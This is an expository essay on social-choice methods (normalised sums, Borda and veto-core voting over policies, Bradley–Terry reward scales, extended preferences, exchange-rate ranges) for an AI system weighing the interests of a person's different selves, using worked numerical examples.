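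The proof is simple for two selves if the ranking depends only on the utilities each option gives them. By anonymity, gains of (5, 0) and (0, 5) must tie. Adding 7 to self 1's utilities and 2 to self 2's doesn't change the ranking, so (12, 2), which is policy A, ties with (7, 7). In the same way, B ties with (6, 6). Both selves prefer (7, 7) to (6, 6), so A ranks above B. Any list of gains ties with one that shares the same total equally, so the list with the larger total ranks higher.

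The common unit enters through cardinal unit comparability, which lists the changes to members' utilities that must make no difference. The list leaves out multiplying different members' utilities by different numbers, so a rule may be sensitive to such changes, as a sum is. If the condition included them, Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem would apply, and the only rules left would let one member settle every conflict. Anonymity makes the weights in the sum equal, and equal weights have a definite meaning only because cardinal unit comparability allows the rule to use a common unit.

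These axioms determine how to rank options at one moment, but the planner also has to trade one moment against another. Kulkarni and Neth assume that the planner maximises a discounted total of future rewards, where the reward can be any increasing function of the sum. The choice of function can change which policy ranks higher. Suppose one policy gives sums of 10 and 0 over two steps, and another gives 4 and 4. Without discounting, adding the sums favours the first policy, but adding their square roots favours the second.

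How the model applies to one person depends on who counts as a member. If the person is a single member whose utilities change, the planner adds up the rewards of whichever self is present. If it took this sum as its reward, the planner would influence the person in Carroll and colleagues' example unless it valued each step at less than a quarter of the step before. If the members are the possible selves, each with fixed utilities, the result is a sum over a fixed set, and the planner does nothing.

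### Normalising by range or variance

Adding the selves' utilities requires a common unit, and *normalisation* constructs one from each self's own utilities. *Range normalisation* rescales each self's utilities so that those of its best and worst options differ by 1. *Variance normalisation* rescales them so that every self's utilities have the same variance, which is the average squared distance from their mean.

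In the running example, self 1's gains range from 0 to 12 and self 2's from 0 to 5. Dividing each self's gains by its range gives B the highest score, 8/12 + 4/5, or about 1.47. Variance normalisation divides instead by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Over the four options, including inaction, this is about 4.38 for self 1 and 1.92 for self 2, and B again has the highest score.

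Suppose a new policy, D, gives self 1 nothing and self 2 a gain of 10. The table excludes lotteries and shows the sums before and after D becomes available, with the highest in bold.

| Policy | Range, without D | Range, with D | Variance, without D | Variance, with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.40 | **1.20** | 3.78 | **3.18** |
| B | **1.47** | 1.07 | **3.91** | 2.91 |
| C | 1.42 | 0.92 | 3.75 | 2.56 |
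| D | – | 1.00 | – | 2.97 |

Adding D, an option that self 2 loves, makes both methods switch from B to A, although neither selects D. D stretches self 2's scale, which shrinks the differences between its other gains, so self 2 gains 2 instead of 4. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule uses the same scaled numbers but shifts in self 2's favour. If it maximises the smallest share, it switches from B to C, because self 2 is now further from its best outcome and has a claim to more.

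Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue that variance is the best basis for normalisation. They focus mainly on moral theories in which a person has some credence, and judge normalisation methods by whether theories with equal credence get an *equal say* in the person's decisions.

They argue that range normalisation violates this standard because it uses only the two extremes. Their character Sophie has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. Range normalisation makes one lie as bad as that outcome, so Sophie must not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. Among selves, it would favour a self that sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable over one that sees many degrees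 between two rare extremes.

Their first argument for variance normalisation is geometric. A self that valued all options equally would have no influence on the choice, so we can measure a self's influence by how far its list of utilities lies from the nearest list in which all the entries are equal. For self 1, the list is (12, 8, 5, 0) and the nearest such list is (6.25, 6.25, 6.25, 6.25). The straight-line distance between them is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances. Other measures of distance support other methods. For example, using the largest difference in any one place leads to range normalisation.

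The second argument comes from the theory of voting. Suppose we don't know how the weight will be spread over the parties, and we give one of them a tiny amount more. The chance that this tips the decision from one option to another is proportional to the difference in value the party sees between them, and so is the party's benefit if the decision does tip. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the difference squared, and averaging over all pairs of options gives a multiple of the variance. Equalising only the chance of tipping the decision would lead to the average absolute difference instead. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance because it is the only method that both arguments support, each under the assumptions they consider most natural.

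They would not normalise over the options in a single decision, as the table does. Normalising that way can lead to cycles. Suppose three selves with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 value three options as follows.

| Self | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (0.4) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second (0.3) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Third (0.3) | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, normalisation keeps only which one each self prefers. Y then beats X by 0.7 to 0.3, Z beats Y by the same margin, and X beats Z by 0.6 to 0.4.

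Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend normalising over all the decisions that the person might face, weighted by how likely each was before the person had any evidence. Adding a new policy to the current options then needn't change the scale. A single decision can also matter more to one self than to another, so relief from severe pain could count for more than better film recommendations if it covered a larger share of the relevant self's scale. They admit that this version is much harder to use, because few people know where an option ranks among all those they might ever have faced.

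### Discovering a comparison or stipulating one

Normalisation might show how much different selves really care, or it might only be a convention for treating them equally. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave this open, and they disagree among themselves about whether giving the selves equal say has any bearing on how much each really cares.

Normalising over the available policies is hard to defend as a way of discovering how the selves' utilities compare. Adding D doesn't change how much self 2 would benefit from B, yet it halves B's value for self 2 on the range-normalised scale. Normalising over all possible decisions avoids that problem but still implies that no self cares more than another overall. Someone in deep apathy and the same person after recovery would have equally strong preferences by definition. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that if utility is only a measure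 of preference, range normalisation is the one way to compare it between people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that variance normalisation also works if utility is understood this way, so preferences alone don't determine a single scale.

Normalisation is easier to defend as a stipulation. It can limit the influence of a self with extreme preferences, even if those preferences really are stronger, or supply a scale where there is no true comparison to find. Like the bargaining rules, the normalised sum is unaffected by multiplying all of one self's rewards by ten, because normalisation removes the factor. It therefore doesn't need a common unit at the start, but it can't reflect a difference in stakes that doesn't appear in the selves' own utilities.

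Anyone who stipulates equal say also needs a reason to treat the selves as equals. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. Selves have a better claim to fairness than theories do, but equal say can still give poor results. Over three steps, each exposure to conspiracy theories lowers ordinary Bob's utility by a third of its range and raises believing Bob's by a third of its range. The range-normalised sum is therefore 1 whether the system converts Bob or leaves him alone, and variance normalisation also produces a tie. Only the separate requirement that no self do worse than under inaction protects ordinary Bob.

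## Choosing by the selves' rankings alone

A designer could choose a policy using only each self's ranking of the policies, as in an election where voters rank the candidates, instead of normalising the selves' rewards and adding them. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) develops such methods for an AI system that serves several people with different reward functions. The methods ignore scale because a system that learns someone's rewards from their behaviour can't distinguish a reward function from the same function doubled, since both make the same behaviour best.

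Their voters are separate people who share one environment. Carroll and colleagues' model takes the same form if we treat $\theta$ as part of the state of the world, so the same mathematics applies to selves.

### A ballot with four options

The *Borda count*, named after the eighteenth-century scholar Jean-Charles de Borda, gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it. With inaction on the ballot, the running example gives the following results.

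| Policy | Points from self 1 | Points from self 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A, B and C tie because the two selves rank them in exactly opposite orders. Even a small difference in weight would break the tie. A would win if self 1's ballot had 51% of the weight, and C would win if self 2's did, but B, the compromise, never wins outright.

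Adding a dominated policy can also break the tie. Suppose policy E gives the selves gains of 10 and 1, so A dominates it. Self 1 ranks E above B and C, while self 2 ranks it above inaction only. With E included, A gets 6 points and B and C get 5 each. Arrow's independence condition forbids this dependence on other options.

The ballot also doesn't show how much each self gains. Self 2 would give the same points if its gains from A, B and C were 2, 2.1 and 5 instead of 2, 4 and 5.

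### Ranking infinitely many policies

An assistant that can randomise has infinitely many policies, so no self could list them all. Alamdari and colleagues measure volumes instead of counting policies. They describe each policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action. Together, these lists of frequencies form a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape that may have many dimensions. To find a party's expected reward, we multiply each frequency by the corresponding reward and add up the results. All the policies that a party values equally therefore lie on one flat slice through the polytope. The party's rank for a policy is the fraction of the volume on the worse side of its slice:

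$$F_\theta(\pi) = \frac{\text{volume of the policies that } \theta \text{ ranks no higher than } \pi}{\text{volume of all policies}}.$$

Changing the unit or the zero of a party's rewards doesn't move the slices, so it doesn't affect the ranks.

In the running example, the frequencies are the probabilities of A, B, C and inaction, and the polytope is a tetrahedron with these options at its corners. Self 2 gains 2 from A. Along the edges from the inaction corner, its gain reaches 2 at A, halfway to B, and two fifths of the way to C. The policies it ranks below A therefore fill 1 × 1/2 × 2/5 = 1/5 of the tetrahedron.

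| Policy | Rank for self 1 | Rank for self 2 | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 1.20 |
| B | 81% | 93% | **1.74** |
| C | 26% | 100% | 1.26 |
| Inaction | 0% | 0% | 0 |

B now has the highest total of the four. A lottery that picks A with about 7% probability and B otherwise scores slightly higher, at 1.75.

The volumes break the tie because a ranking of all lotteries contains more information than a ranking of four options. If self 2's gains were 2, 2.1 and 5, its rank for B would fall to 44%, and A would have the highest total. So the method uses the relative sizes of each self's own gains, as the Nash rule does.

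It still can't take into account that one self has more at stake than another. The third self from earlier, which gains 0.001 from A and nothing from B or C, ranks A at 100% and the others at 0%. Adding this self raises A's total to 2.20 and leaves B's at 1.74, so a negligible interest decides the choice among the four options, as it did under the Nash rule.

The volumes also depend on how the designer describes the policies. Suppose the assistant could carry out C in nine ways, such as nine wordings of the same advice, and the designer lists each as a separate action. Most lotteries now give C a large share of the probability, and self 2 ranks most of them above B. Self 2's rank for B falls from 93% to 24%, and B's total falls to 1.24. C's total is still 1.26, so C overtakes B even though no self's gains have changed.

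### Approval, vetoes and Borda over the polytope

Under *approval voting*, each self approves every policy that it ranks above a chosen fraction of all policies, and the policy with the most approvals wins. If the fraction is 80%, both selves approve B, while only one approves A and only one approves C. If it is 90%, self 1 no longer approves B, so A, B and C tie with one approval each.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that, for any number of parties, there is a policy that every party ranks above at least 1/e (about 37%) of all policies. The policy at the polytope's centre of gravity is one example. For approval thresholds up to this level, a designer can efficiently find a policy that everyone approves, given a routine for estimating volumes. For thresholds above 7/8, finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. A related rule,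 which can also be computed efficiently, maximises the lowest rank that any party gives the policy.

The *proportional veto core*, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, gives any group containing x% of the parties the power to veto x% of the policies. A group making up a fraction $s$ of the parties can block a policy if the policies that all its members prefer to it fill more than $1 - s$ of the volume. The version for polytopes adds a small tolerance. In the running example, each self is half of the parties, so it can block a policy alone if it prefers more than half of the tetrahedron to that policy. Self 2 prefers 80% of the tetrahedron to A, and self 1 prefers 74% of it to C, so B is the only one of the three that is not blocked.

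Some policy always survives, and it is Pareto efficient up to the tolerance. To find one, the designer lets the parties take turns removing the part of the polytope they like least, each removing about an equal share. Describing the entire core is harder, and *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) lists it as an open problem when there are infinitely many options. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) mentions practical uses of the idea in choosing sites for wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel.

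Alamdari and colleagues suspect that finding the policy with the largest sum of ranks, or Borda total, is NP-hard, but they have not proved it. They approximate this policy by optimising over many yes-or-no variables. They show that if every party ranks a policy above a fraction $q$ of all policies, its Borda total is at least $q$ times the largest possible.

In the experiment, an inspector could visit at most one of five warehouses at a time, and the parties cared about incidents at different warehouses. Each party's penalties were multiplied by a random factor, so the parties' reward scales differed arbitrarily. The table gives the Gini index of the results, which is 0 when all parties do equally well.

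| Rule | Five parties, one warehouse each | Ten parties, random sets of warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of rewards | 0.439 | 0.202 |
| Protecting the worst-off party | 0.286 | 0.213 |
| Approval at 80% | 0.123 | 0.135 |
| Approval at 90% | 0.079 | 0.126 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.103 |
| Largest minimum rank | 0.019 | 0.063 |

The sum of rewards achieved the highest total reward by almost ignoring one party. But the researchers calculated the Gini index after rescaling each party's rewards to run from 0 to 1. This is reasonable if differences of scale are noise, as they were here. If a party with large penalties really had more to lose, some of the inequality measured this way would be justified. On this problem, which had 243 states, sampling policies to estimate the volumes took up to two hours, and each rule then took less than ten minutes to run.

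### Do equal votes compare the voters?

Critics can object that the Borda count replaces a comparison of utilities with a comparison of ranks. On the four-option ballot, moving from A to B takes one point from self 1 and gives one to self 2, so the count treats the loss and the gain as equal. When the count uses volumes, its unit is a percentage of all policies. Formally, the Borda count is another normalised sum, like those based on range and variance, but it stretches some parts of a self's scale more than others.

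One defence accepts ranks as a rough measure of intensity. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) discusses the economist Eric Maskin's argument that Arrow's independence condition is too strict. Maskin would let the ranking of two options depend also on how many others each voter places between them, since a wide gap suggests a strong preference. But a voter can place many options between two that they value almost equally, as self 1 would if the ballot listed dozens of minor variants of B. Even if gaps did measure intensity for each voter, the same gap could matter more to one voter than to another.

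A different defence is that equal votes give voters the equal say they are entitled to, and don't measure how much the result matters to each of them. In a national election, someone whose livelihood depends on the result has the same single vote as someone who barely cares, and few people conclude that the result matters equally to both. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, take a similar view of the veto core, which they use to choose a statement that a divided group can accept. They weight possible statements by how likely some source, such as a language model, is to produce them, and describe this distribution as a yardstick for how much influence each group deserves.

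This makes the dependence on how options are described a matter of choice, and sometimes an advantage. In one of their examples, a model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority otherwise. Because the insult has so little weight, even a small minority can veto it. A rule that treated all the neutral versions as one option would let a slight majority choose the insult. But when voters are evenly divided, a small change in the weights can change the result. In one of their proofs, half the voters prefer each of two options, and moving a little weight from one option to the other reverses which one the core accepts.

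The procedural defence suits vetoes better than Borda totals, because the core gives each party a right to exclude policies and never adds one party's ranks to another's. But if equal votes imply nothing about welfare, B's win is no evidence that B is better for the person than A.

People can easily mistake a vote count for a measurement, as research on training AI models shows. Developers often ask people to choose between pairs of responses, then fit a reward function to the choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard method, under ideal conditions, ranks responses by their Borda scores, although developers usually present it as estimating how good the responses are. The choices can look the same whether everyone is indifferent or the population is split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Near-duplicate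 responses can also change the learned rewards. Giving less weight to responses with many near-duplicates fixes this, but only relative to a chosen measure of similarity.

More data about each voter doesn't settle how to compare voters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no method can always find the best model from pairwise choices alone, even for a single evaluator. A choice looks the same whether the better response corrects dangerous medical advice or merely improves the style. They therefore collected over 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for each improvement. To put different people's answers on one scale, they propose dividing each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, which is variance normalisation again.

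People who accept equal votes still disagree about what a vote entitles someone to. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that standard training can give everything to a group with barely more than half the voters. They want the probability of each response to reflect how many voters rank it first. For two selves with equal votes, exact proportionality means tossing a coin between A and C, so the compromise is never chosen. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, instead consider a fixed rule that ranks many batches of options over time. They ask that a group with 30% of the voters agree with at least 30% of the resulting pairwise rankings, and show that a suitable kind of average of the voters' scoring weights achieves this if the options are spread evenly in all directions. The ordinary average can leave a minority agreeing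 with almost none of the rankings.

### When the voters are selves

Of these studies, *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) is the closest to the case of selves. Its voters are principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness. It shows that a reward model trained on the principles' choices can score one response above another that every principle ranks higher. This can happen with linear reward models, with polynomials of any fixed degree, and with some simple neural networks. A designer who trained an assistant on the selves' rankings would therefore have to check separately that the result was Pareto efficient.

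Bob's case shows that voting can't replace comparing policies with inaction either. The two Bobs rank all policies in opposite orders, so every policy has the same Borda total. In the veto core, each Bob can veto the half of the policies he likes least. This leaves policies that show him conspiracy theories on about half the steps. Ordinary Bob would be better off without the system, even though such a policy might be a fair compromise between two citizens.

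The procedural defence is also weaker for selves. Chooi and colleagues say that the distribution over options must be broadly acceptable to the voters. Citizens can debate it beforehand, but ordinary Bob and believing Bob can't. Only the self who is present can answer the designer's questions or vote strategically. Alamdari and colleagues expect that their rules could sometimes let parties gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can in ordinary elections. Every citizen has that opportunity, but energised Diana could use it to secure more nudges while tired Diana had no chance to respond.

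Giving selves equal votes is also difficult in practice. It is unclear how many selves to count, and if a developer trained an assistant on one person's choices over a year, the standard method would count choices rather than selves. If the person gave most of their feedback late at night, their tired self would get most of the votes.

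## Can the selves of one person be compared?

A designer who knew how much a unit of self 2's reward was worth in units of self 1's reward could add up the gains without normalising them or holding a vote. Sceptics think that nobody can know this, or that there is nothing to know. They point out that a self's choices fix its utilities only up to a positive multiplier and an added constant. But Carroll and colleagues define a self's reward function as the output of a learning technique, and such techniques produce definite numbers. Sceptics therefore have to explain why the scale of those numbers can't be trusted.

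### How a reward model gets its scale

Developers usually learn rewards from people's choices between pairs of options, using the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, each option $i$ has a strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i / (p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ turns strengths into rewards:

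$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

If a self chooses $i$ over $j$ 73% of the time, its reward for $i$ is 1 higher than its reward for $j$. At 88% the difference is 2, and at 98% it is 4. Adding a constant to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so the developer has to fix the constant by convention, as the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

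The multiplier looks less arbitrary, because doubling every reward would change the probabilities. But an assumption about noise is what fixes it. Halpern and colleagues explain that the formula corresponds to adding a random error to the value of each option, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. The model gives these errors the same size for everyone. If a self's true utilities are $u_i$ and $u_j$, and its errors are $s$ times the assumed size, the model will learn

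$$r_i - r_j = \frac{u_i - u_j}{s}.$$

The learned rewards therefore measure each self's preferences in units of its own noise. Suppose two selves each prefer one option to another by 4 units, but one has $s = 1$ and the other $s = 4$. The first picks its preferred option 98% of the time and the second 73% of the time, so the model assigns them reward differences of 4 and 1, even though the second self may have chosen less consistently only because it was tired. If a self always picks the same option, the fit to the data keeps improving as the estimated difference grows, so there is no finite best estimate.

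How carefully one self answers the questions could decide whether the assistant chooses A, B or C. Suppose the two selves' actual gains are in a common unit and self 1 answers with $s = 1$. If self 2 also answers with $s = 1$, the sum of the learned gains is largest under A. If self 2 answers more carefully, with $s = 0.4$, its learned gains from A, B and C are 5, 10 and 12.5, and the sum is largest under B. With $s = 0.25$, they are 8, 16 and 20, and the sum is largest under C.

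Carroll and colleagues call the Bradley–Terry assumption clearly wrong as a description of people, and cite earlier results showing that no method can learn people's biases in general. More data of the same sort wouldn't help. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong preferences are, observes that if people compare code only with code, their choices can't be used to compare its utility with that of other kinds of work. Selves pose a similar problem, because each one compares options by its own standards and no choice compares one self's standards with another's. Pooling all the answers in one model only hides the problem. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling the answers of people who disagree produces a score that depends on how the developer sampled the comparisons and fitted the model, and doesn't recover a neutral human preference.

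Selves who don't exist yet pose a further difficulty, because nobody can ask believing Bob anything while Bob is still his ordinary self. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning such a self's rewards from other people already in the same state of mind, assuming that people in the same state share a reward function. Comparing the two Bobs would then depend on comparing Bob with strangers, which raises all the problems of comparing different people.

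### Selves that respond to each other's reports

Perhaps the selves could supply the scale by reporting how much they care. Carroll and colleagues consider a version of this idea while defending their conspiracy theory example. A critic might argue that if conversion were so bad for ordinary Bob, his score for it should grow with the number of remaining steps until it outweighed everything believing Bob would gain.

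If each step counts only for the Bob who is present, three steps of conversion total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. If ordinary Bob raises his reported loss to 200, the total for conversion falls to 0 and the system leaves him alone. But if believing Bob can also change his report, he can claim a gain of 150 per step, which brings the total back to 100. Ordinary Bob then reports a loss of 300, believing Bob reports a gain of 200, and so on without limit.

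A cap on reported rewards would stop the escalation, but each self would then report the most extreme numbers allowed, and the designer who set the cap would in effect have set the scale. So reports can't settle the comparison if the selves choose them to influence the result. The selves' utilities may still be comparable, just as a house may be worth more to one of two people haggling over it even if both lie about what it is worth to them. Carroll and colleagues stay neutral on whether selves are comparable.

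### What the selves share

The selves of one person have far more in common than two strangers do. They share a body, many memories and, usually, most of their preferences. The two Bobs disagree about conspiracy theories, but they presumably find a toothache equally unpleasant.

People also compare their selves all the time. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, gives the examples of someone judging that they were happier at university than at school, or that they would enjoy learning the piano more now than as a teenager. Anyone deciding whether to start psychotherapy or try an addictive drug is choosing between possible future selves with different desires. Pivato thinks that people who can make such judgements can probably also make some comparisons between different people.

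He also argues that we can't make some decisions sensibly without such comparisons. For example, a severely depressed patient who takes antidepressants may stop wanting to die, and different treatments may produce slightly different people. Choosing a treatment involves comparing those people's preferences.

A sceptic can accept that people make these judgements but doubt that they are accurate. Memory gives the judgements some support, but people can remember only their earlier selves on the path they took. Cook Taylor and teacher Taylor would both remember being stuck, so each could compare life before and after the change. But the assistant needs to compare cook Taylor with teacher Taylor, and neither would remember being the other.

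### Extended preferences

Harsanyi (1953), in *Welfare economics of variable tastes*, considered how to judge policies when tastes are not fixed. His best-known answer, which he developed over the following decades, relies on *extended preferences*. An ordinary preference ranks outcomes, while an extended preference ranks being one person in one situation against being another person in another. As Adler (2014) explains in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, a spectator is meant to form an extended preference by imagining having someone else's circumstances together with that person's tastes. One of Harsanyi's examples is the choice between eating meat with your actual tastes and eating fish with quite different ones.

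If a spectator's preferences among lotteries over lives as the different selves satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, one utility function covers all the lives and provides a common unit. Suppose the spectator has an equal chance of living as self 1 or self 2 and is indifferent between policies B and C. Moving from B to C lowers self 1's utility by three units and raises self 2's by one. On Harsanyi's approach, one unit for self 2 is therefore worth three units for self 1.

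Harsanyi also had to assume that all spectators would have the same extended preferences, and that their choices among lotteries measure differences in well-being. Adler sees no good reason for the first assumption and considers the second disputable, because a spectator might be averse to risks in well-being itself. He then raises two objections to the act of imagining.

One objection is that a spectator can't have some of the attributes that the exercise requires. Sue Dean, born in 1980, is asked to compare being Cleopatra with being Shakespeare. But on a plausible view of personal identity, nobody born centuries earlier could have been Sue, so she is comparing two impossible situations. She might instead compare only how the two lives feel from the inside. Adler replies that this leaves out something important, since Shakespeare's life went better than that of a double who had all the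 same experiences but wrote bad plays.

The other objection is that spectators can have preferences of the wrong kind. In Adler's example, five people have incomes ranging from \$20,000 to \$100,000. A spectator who cares equally about all five won't mind whether she is the richest or the poorest, because the distribution is the same either way. Her indifference doesn't show that the richest and the poorest are equally well off.

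The objection about impossible attributes is much weaker for selves. Ordinary Bob and believing Bob have the same parents and birthday, and in the model ordinary Bob could become believing Bob. But the objection about the wrong kind of preference is at least as strong. Ordinary Bob may dread becoming a believer because he values the truth, or because he thinks believers do harm, and neither reason shows that believing Bob's life would go badly for him. The two Bobs are also unlikely to agree as spectators, since each would tend to rank his own outlook higher.

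Adler proposes replacing empathy with sympathy, by which he means care and concern for someone. Instead of imagining being Cleopatra, Sue Dean can ask what she would want for Cleopatra if she cared about nobody else, for instance whether Cleopatra should die of a snakebite or live on as a prisoner of the Romans. This works for comparing two outcomes for one person but not for comparing two people, because no one can care only about Maurice and only about Jean at the same time. Adler therefore asks the spectator simply to judge which of them is better off, and treats agreement among well-informed spectators as strong evidence.

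That final step assumes that spectators can already make the comparison. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, objects that Adler's and Harsanyi's accounts provide at most an ordering, and do not show how much stronger one person's preference is than another's. If he is right, a sympathetic friend might be able to tell which self was better off, but a weighted sum also requires the sizes of the gains. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, find extended preferences easier to make sense of than earlier critics did, but conclude that such preferences are not a promising way to defend the view that well-being consists in getting what one prefers.

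Sympathy could help in a different way, if we treat all the selves as one person. A friend who cares wholeheartedly about Taylor could rank the two careers for Taylor as a whole, without first working out how to weigh the cook's utility against the teacher's. But Taylor's friends might disagree, and the designer would then have to choose which friend to follow.

### When the standard changes too

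Two philosophers have argued that changing preferences make comparison harder. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* (2006), Voorhoeve looks for a measure of welfare that a society could use in public decisions even though its members disagree about what makes a life go well. As far as is reasonable, each person should be able to see that the measure includes what they want for themselves, weighted by how much they care about it. Measuring how far people's preferences are satisfied seems to meet these requirements.

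Voorhoeve argues that preference change undermines the case for this measure. People care about which preferences they have, and they can change their minds about which are good to have. Aneri, who is deciding whether to join the police, might be dismayed at the thought of coming to value conformity, however satisfied she would then be. A measure that counts only satisfaction leaves out this concern. Extended preferences could include it, because they rank lives together with the tastes of whoever lives them. But Aneri's extended preferences might also change once she joined the police, leaving no fixed ranking by which to compare her two possible selves.

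Baumann (2018), in *What Will Be Best for Me?*, argues that comparing one person's possible future selves raises much the same problems as comparing different people. In Baumann's example, Simone is deciding whether to have a child, and she will be glad of whichever choice she makes. She is choosing on behalf of her future self, so Baumann sets her present preferences aside.

Simone might use range normalisation to compare how satisfied her two future selves would be, but each self's score depends on its range of options. In Baumann's example, someone's score might fall from 0.78 to 0.58 when they discover a new best option, although nothing in their life has got worse. The two future Simones would have different ranges of options, so comparing their scores would be like calling a high jumper who came second a better athlete than a marathon runner who came third.

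Baumann thinks comparing happiness raises similar problems. One Simone might be capable of greater happiness than the other, or might distinguish fifteen degrees of it where the other distinguished five. They might also have different standards for a happy life. Many people would call Wittgenstein's life unhappy, but he is said to have called it wonderful. Baumann concludes that Simone may have no reason to choose either way.

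The argument about ranges is a good reason not to treat normalised scores as measures of well-being, but it doesn't rule out every other scale. The argument about capacities for happiness partly defeats itself, because saying that one Simone can be happier than the other already compares the two. The argument about standards is the hardest to answer, and is close to Voorhoeve's.

Baumann accepts some comparisons. He is sure that joining the French Foreign Legion would make him miserable and that staying a civilian would be fine. But he doubts that such rough comparisons could help Simone, and says that anyone who relies on them should show how to make them work.

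### Exchange rates within a range

Partial comparability is the idea that rough comparisons could support a ranking that leaves some options unranked. According to Pivato, Amartya Sen first suggested it in the early 1970s. In Pivato's example, Zara and her family are healthy and safe, while Juan's family are suffering in a concentration camp. Few people would hesitate to say that Zara is better off than Juan, but they might not know how to compare her with a neighbour in similar circumstances.

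The idea can be applied to sums by allowing a range of exchange rates instead of a single one. One policy ranks above another if it has the larger weighted sum at every rate in the range. In the running example, let one unit for self 2 be worth $k$ units for self 1. The table shows the sums for several values of $k$, with the largest in bold.

| Exchange rate $k$ | A: $12 + 2k$ | B: $8 + 4k$ | C: $5 + 5k$ |
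|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **14** | 12 | 10 |
| 2.2 | 16.4 | **16.8** | 16 |
| 2.5 | 17 | **18** | 17.5 |
| 2.8 | 17.6 | **19.2** | 19 |
| 4 | 20 | 24 | **25** |

If the designer knows only that $k$ is between 2.2 and 2.8, the sum still selects B for every value in that range. A and C remain unranked because A is ahead at 2.2 and C at 2.8, but the assistant doesn't need to rank them to choose B. Maximising the smallest gain and the Nash rule also select B throughout the range, so people who disagree about which rule is fair could still agree on the policy.

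A wider range of exchange rates rules out fewer policies. If $k$ is between 1 and 2.8, C is ruled out because B has a larger sum at every rate below 3, but A and B both remain. If $k$ is between 1.5 and 4, none of the three can be ruled out. If every positive rate is allowed, the ranking becomes Pareto dominance. If moving from one policy to another changes the selves' gains by $d_1$ and $d_2$, the sum $d_1 + k d_2$ is nonnegative at every positive $k$ only if neither $d_1$ nor $d_2$ is negative, so the move makes neither self worse off. Relying on Pareto efficiency alone is therefore the limiting case in which the designer knows nothing about the exchange rate.

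Rough comparisons won't help when the options are closely matched. Suppose again that cook Taylor and teacher Taylor each gain 1 from their own career and 0.5 from the other. Cooking has the larger sum if a unit for the cook is worth more than a unit for the teacher, and teaching does if it is worth less. If our rough comparison allows for both possibilities, it leaves the choice open. Simone's decision may be like this, in which case Baumann's conclusion about her would stand.

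Pivato offers two interpretations of the gaps in such a ranking. There may be a true exchange rate that we don't know, or there may be no fact about the rate beyond its limits. On the first interpretation, we could use the average of the possible rates, but the result can depend on whose unit we hold fixed. Suppose a unit for self 2 is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4 units for self 1. The average is 2.5, and B has the largest sum. Measured the other way round, the same beliefs make a unit for self 1 equally likely to be worth 1 or 0.25 units for self 2. The average is then 0.625, and A has the largest sum, with 9.5 against 9 for B. Requiring a policy to win at every rate avoids this problem, because the choice of unit doesn't affect which policy wins at any given rate.

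### Evidence that could narrow the range

A designer could look for experiences that probably matter equally to both selves and use them as yardsticks. Suppose self 1 would give up 5 units to avoid a night of toothache and self 2 would give up 2. If the toothache is equally bad for both, a unit for self 2 is worth 2.5 units for self 1. Other yardsticks, such as a missed meal or a sleepless night, might give slightly different rates, but the designer would choose B at any rate between 2.2 and 2.8.

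This method also deals with part of the noise problem. If self 2 answers carelessly, all its learned rewards shrink in the same proportion, including the one for avoiding toothache. If they halve, the calculated exchange rate doubles from 2.5 to 5, so self 2's gains keep the same value in self 1's units. The method still assumes that the yardstick matters equally to both selves. A shared body makes that plausible for toothache, though less so if one self is severely depressed. Gandjour describes a similar assumption in the work of the philosopher Mauro Rossi, who argues that interpreting other people's behaviour already commits us to believing that they would form the same preferences as we would in the same circumstances.

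The noise would also have to be the same on every question, and a study of moral choices suggests that it isn't. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared in every session. On average, people changed their answers to the repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

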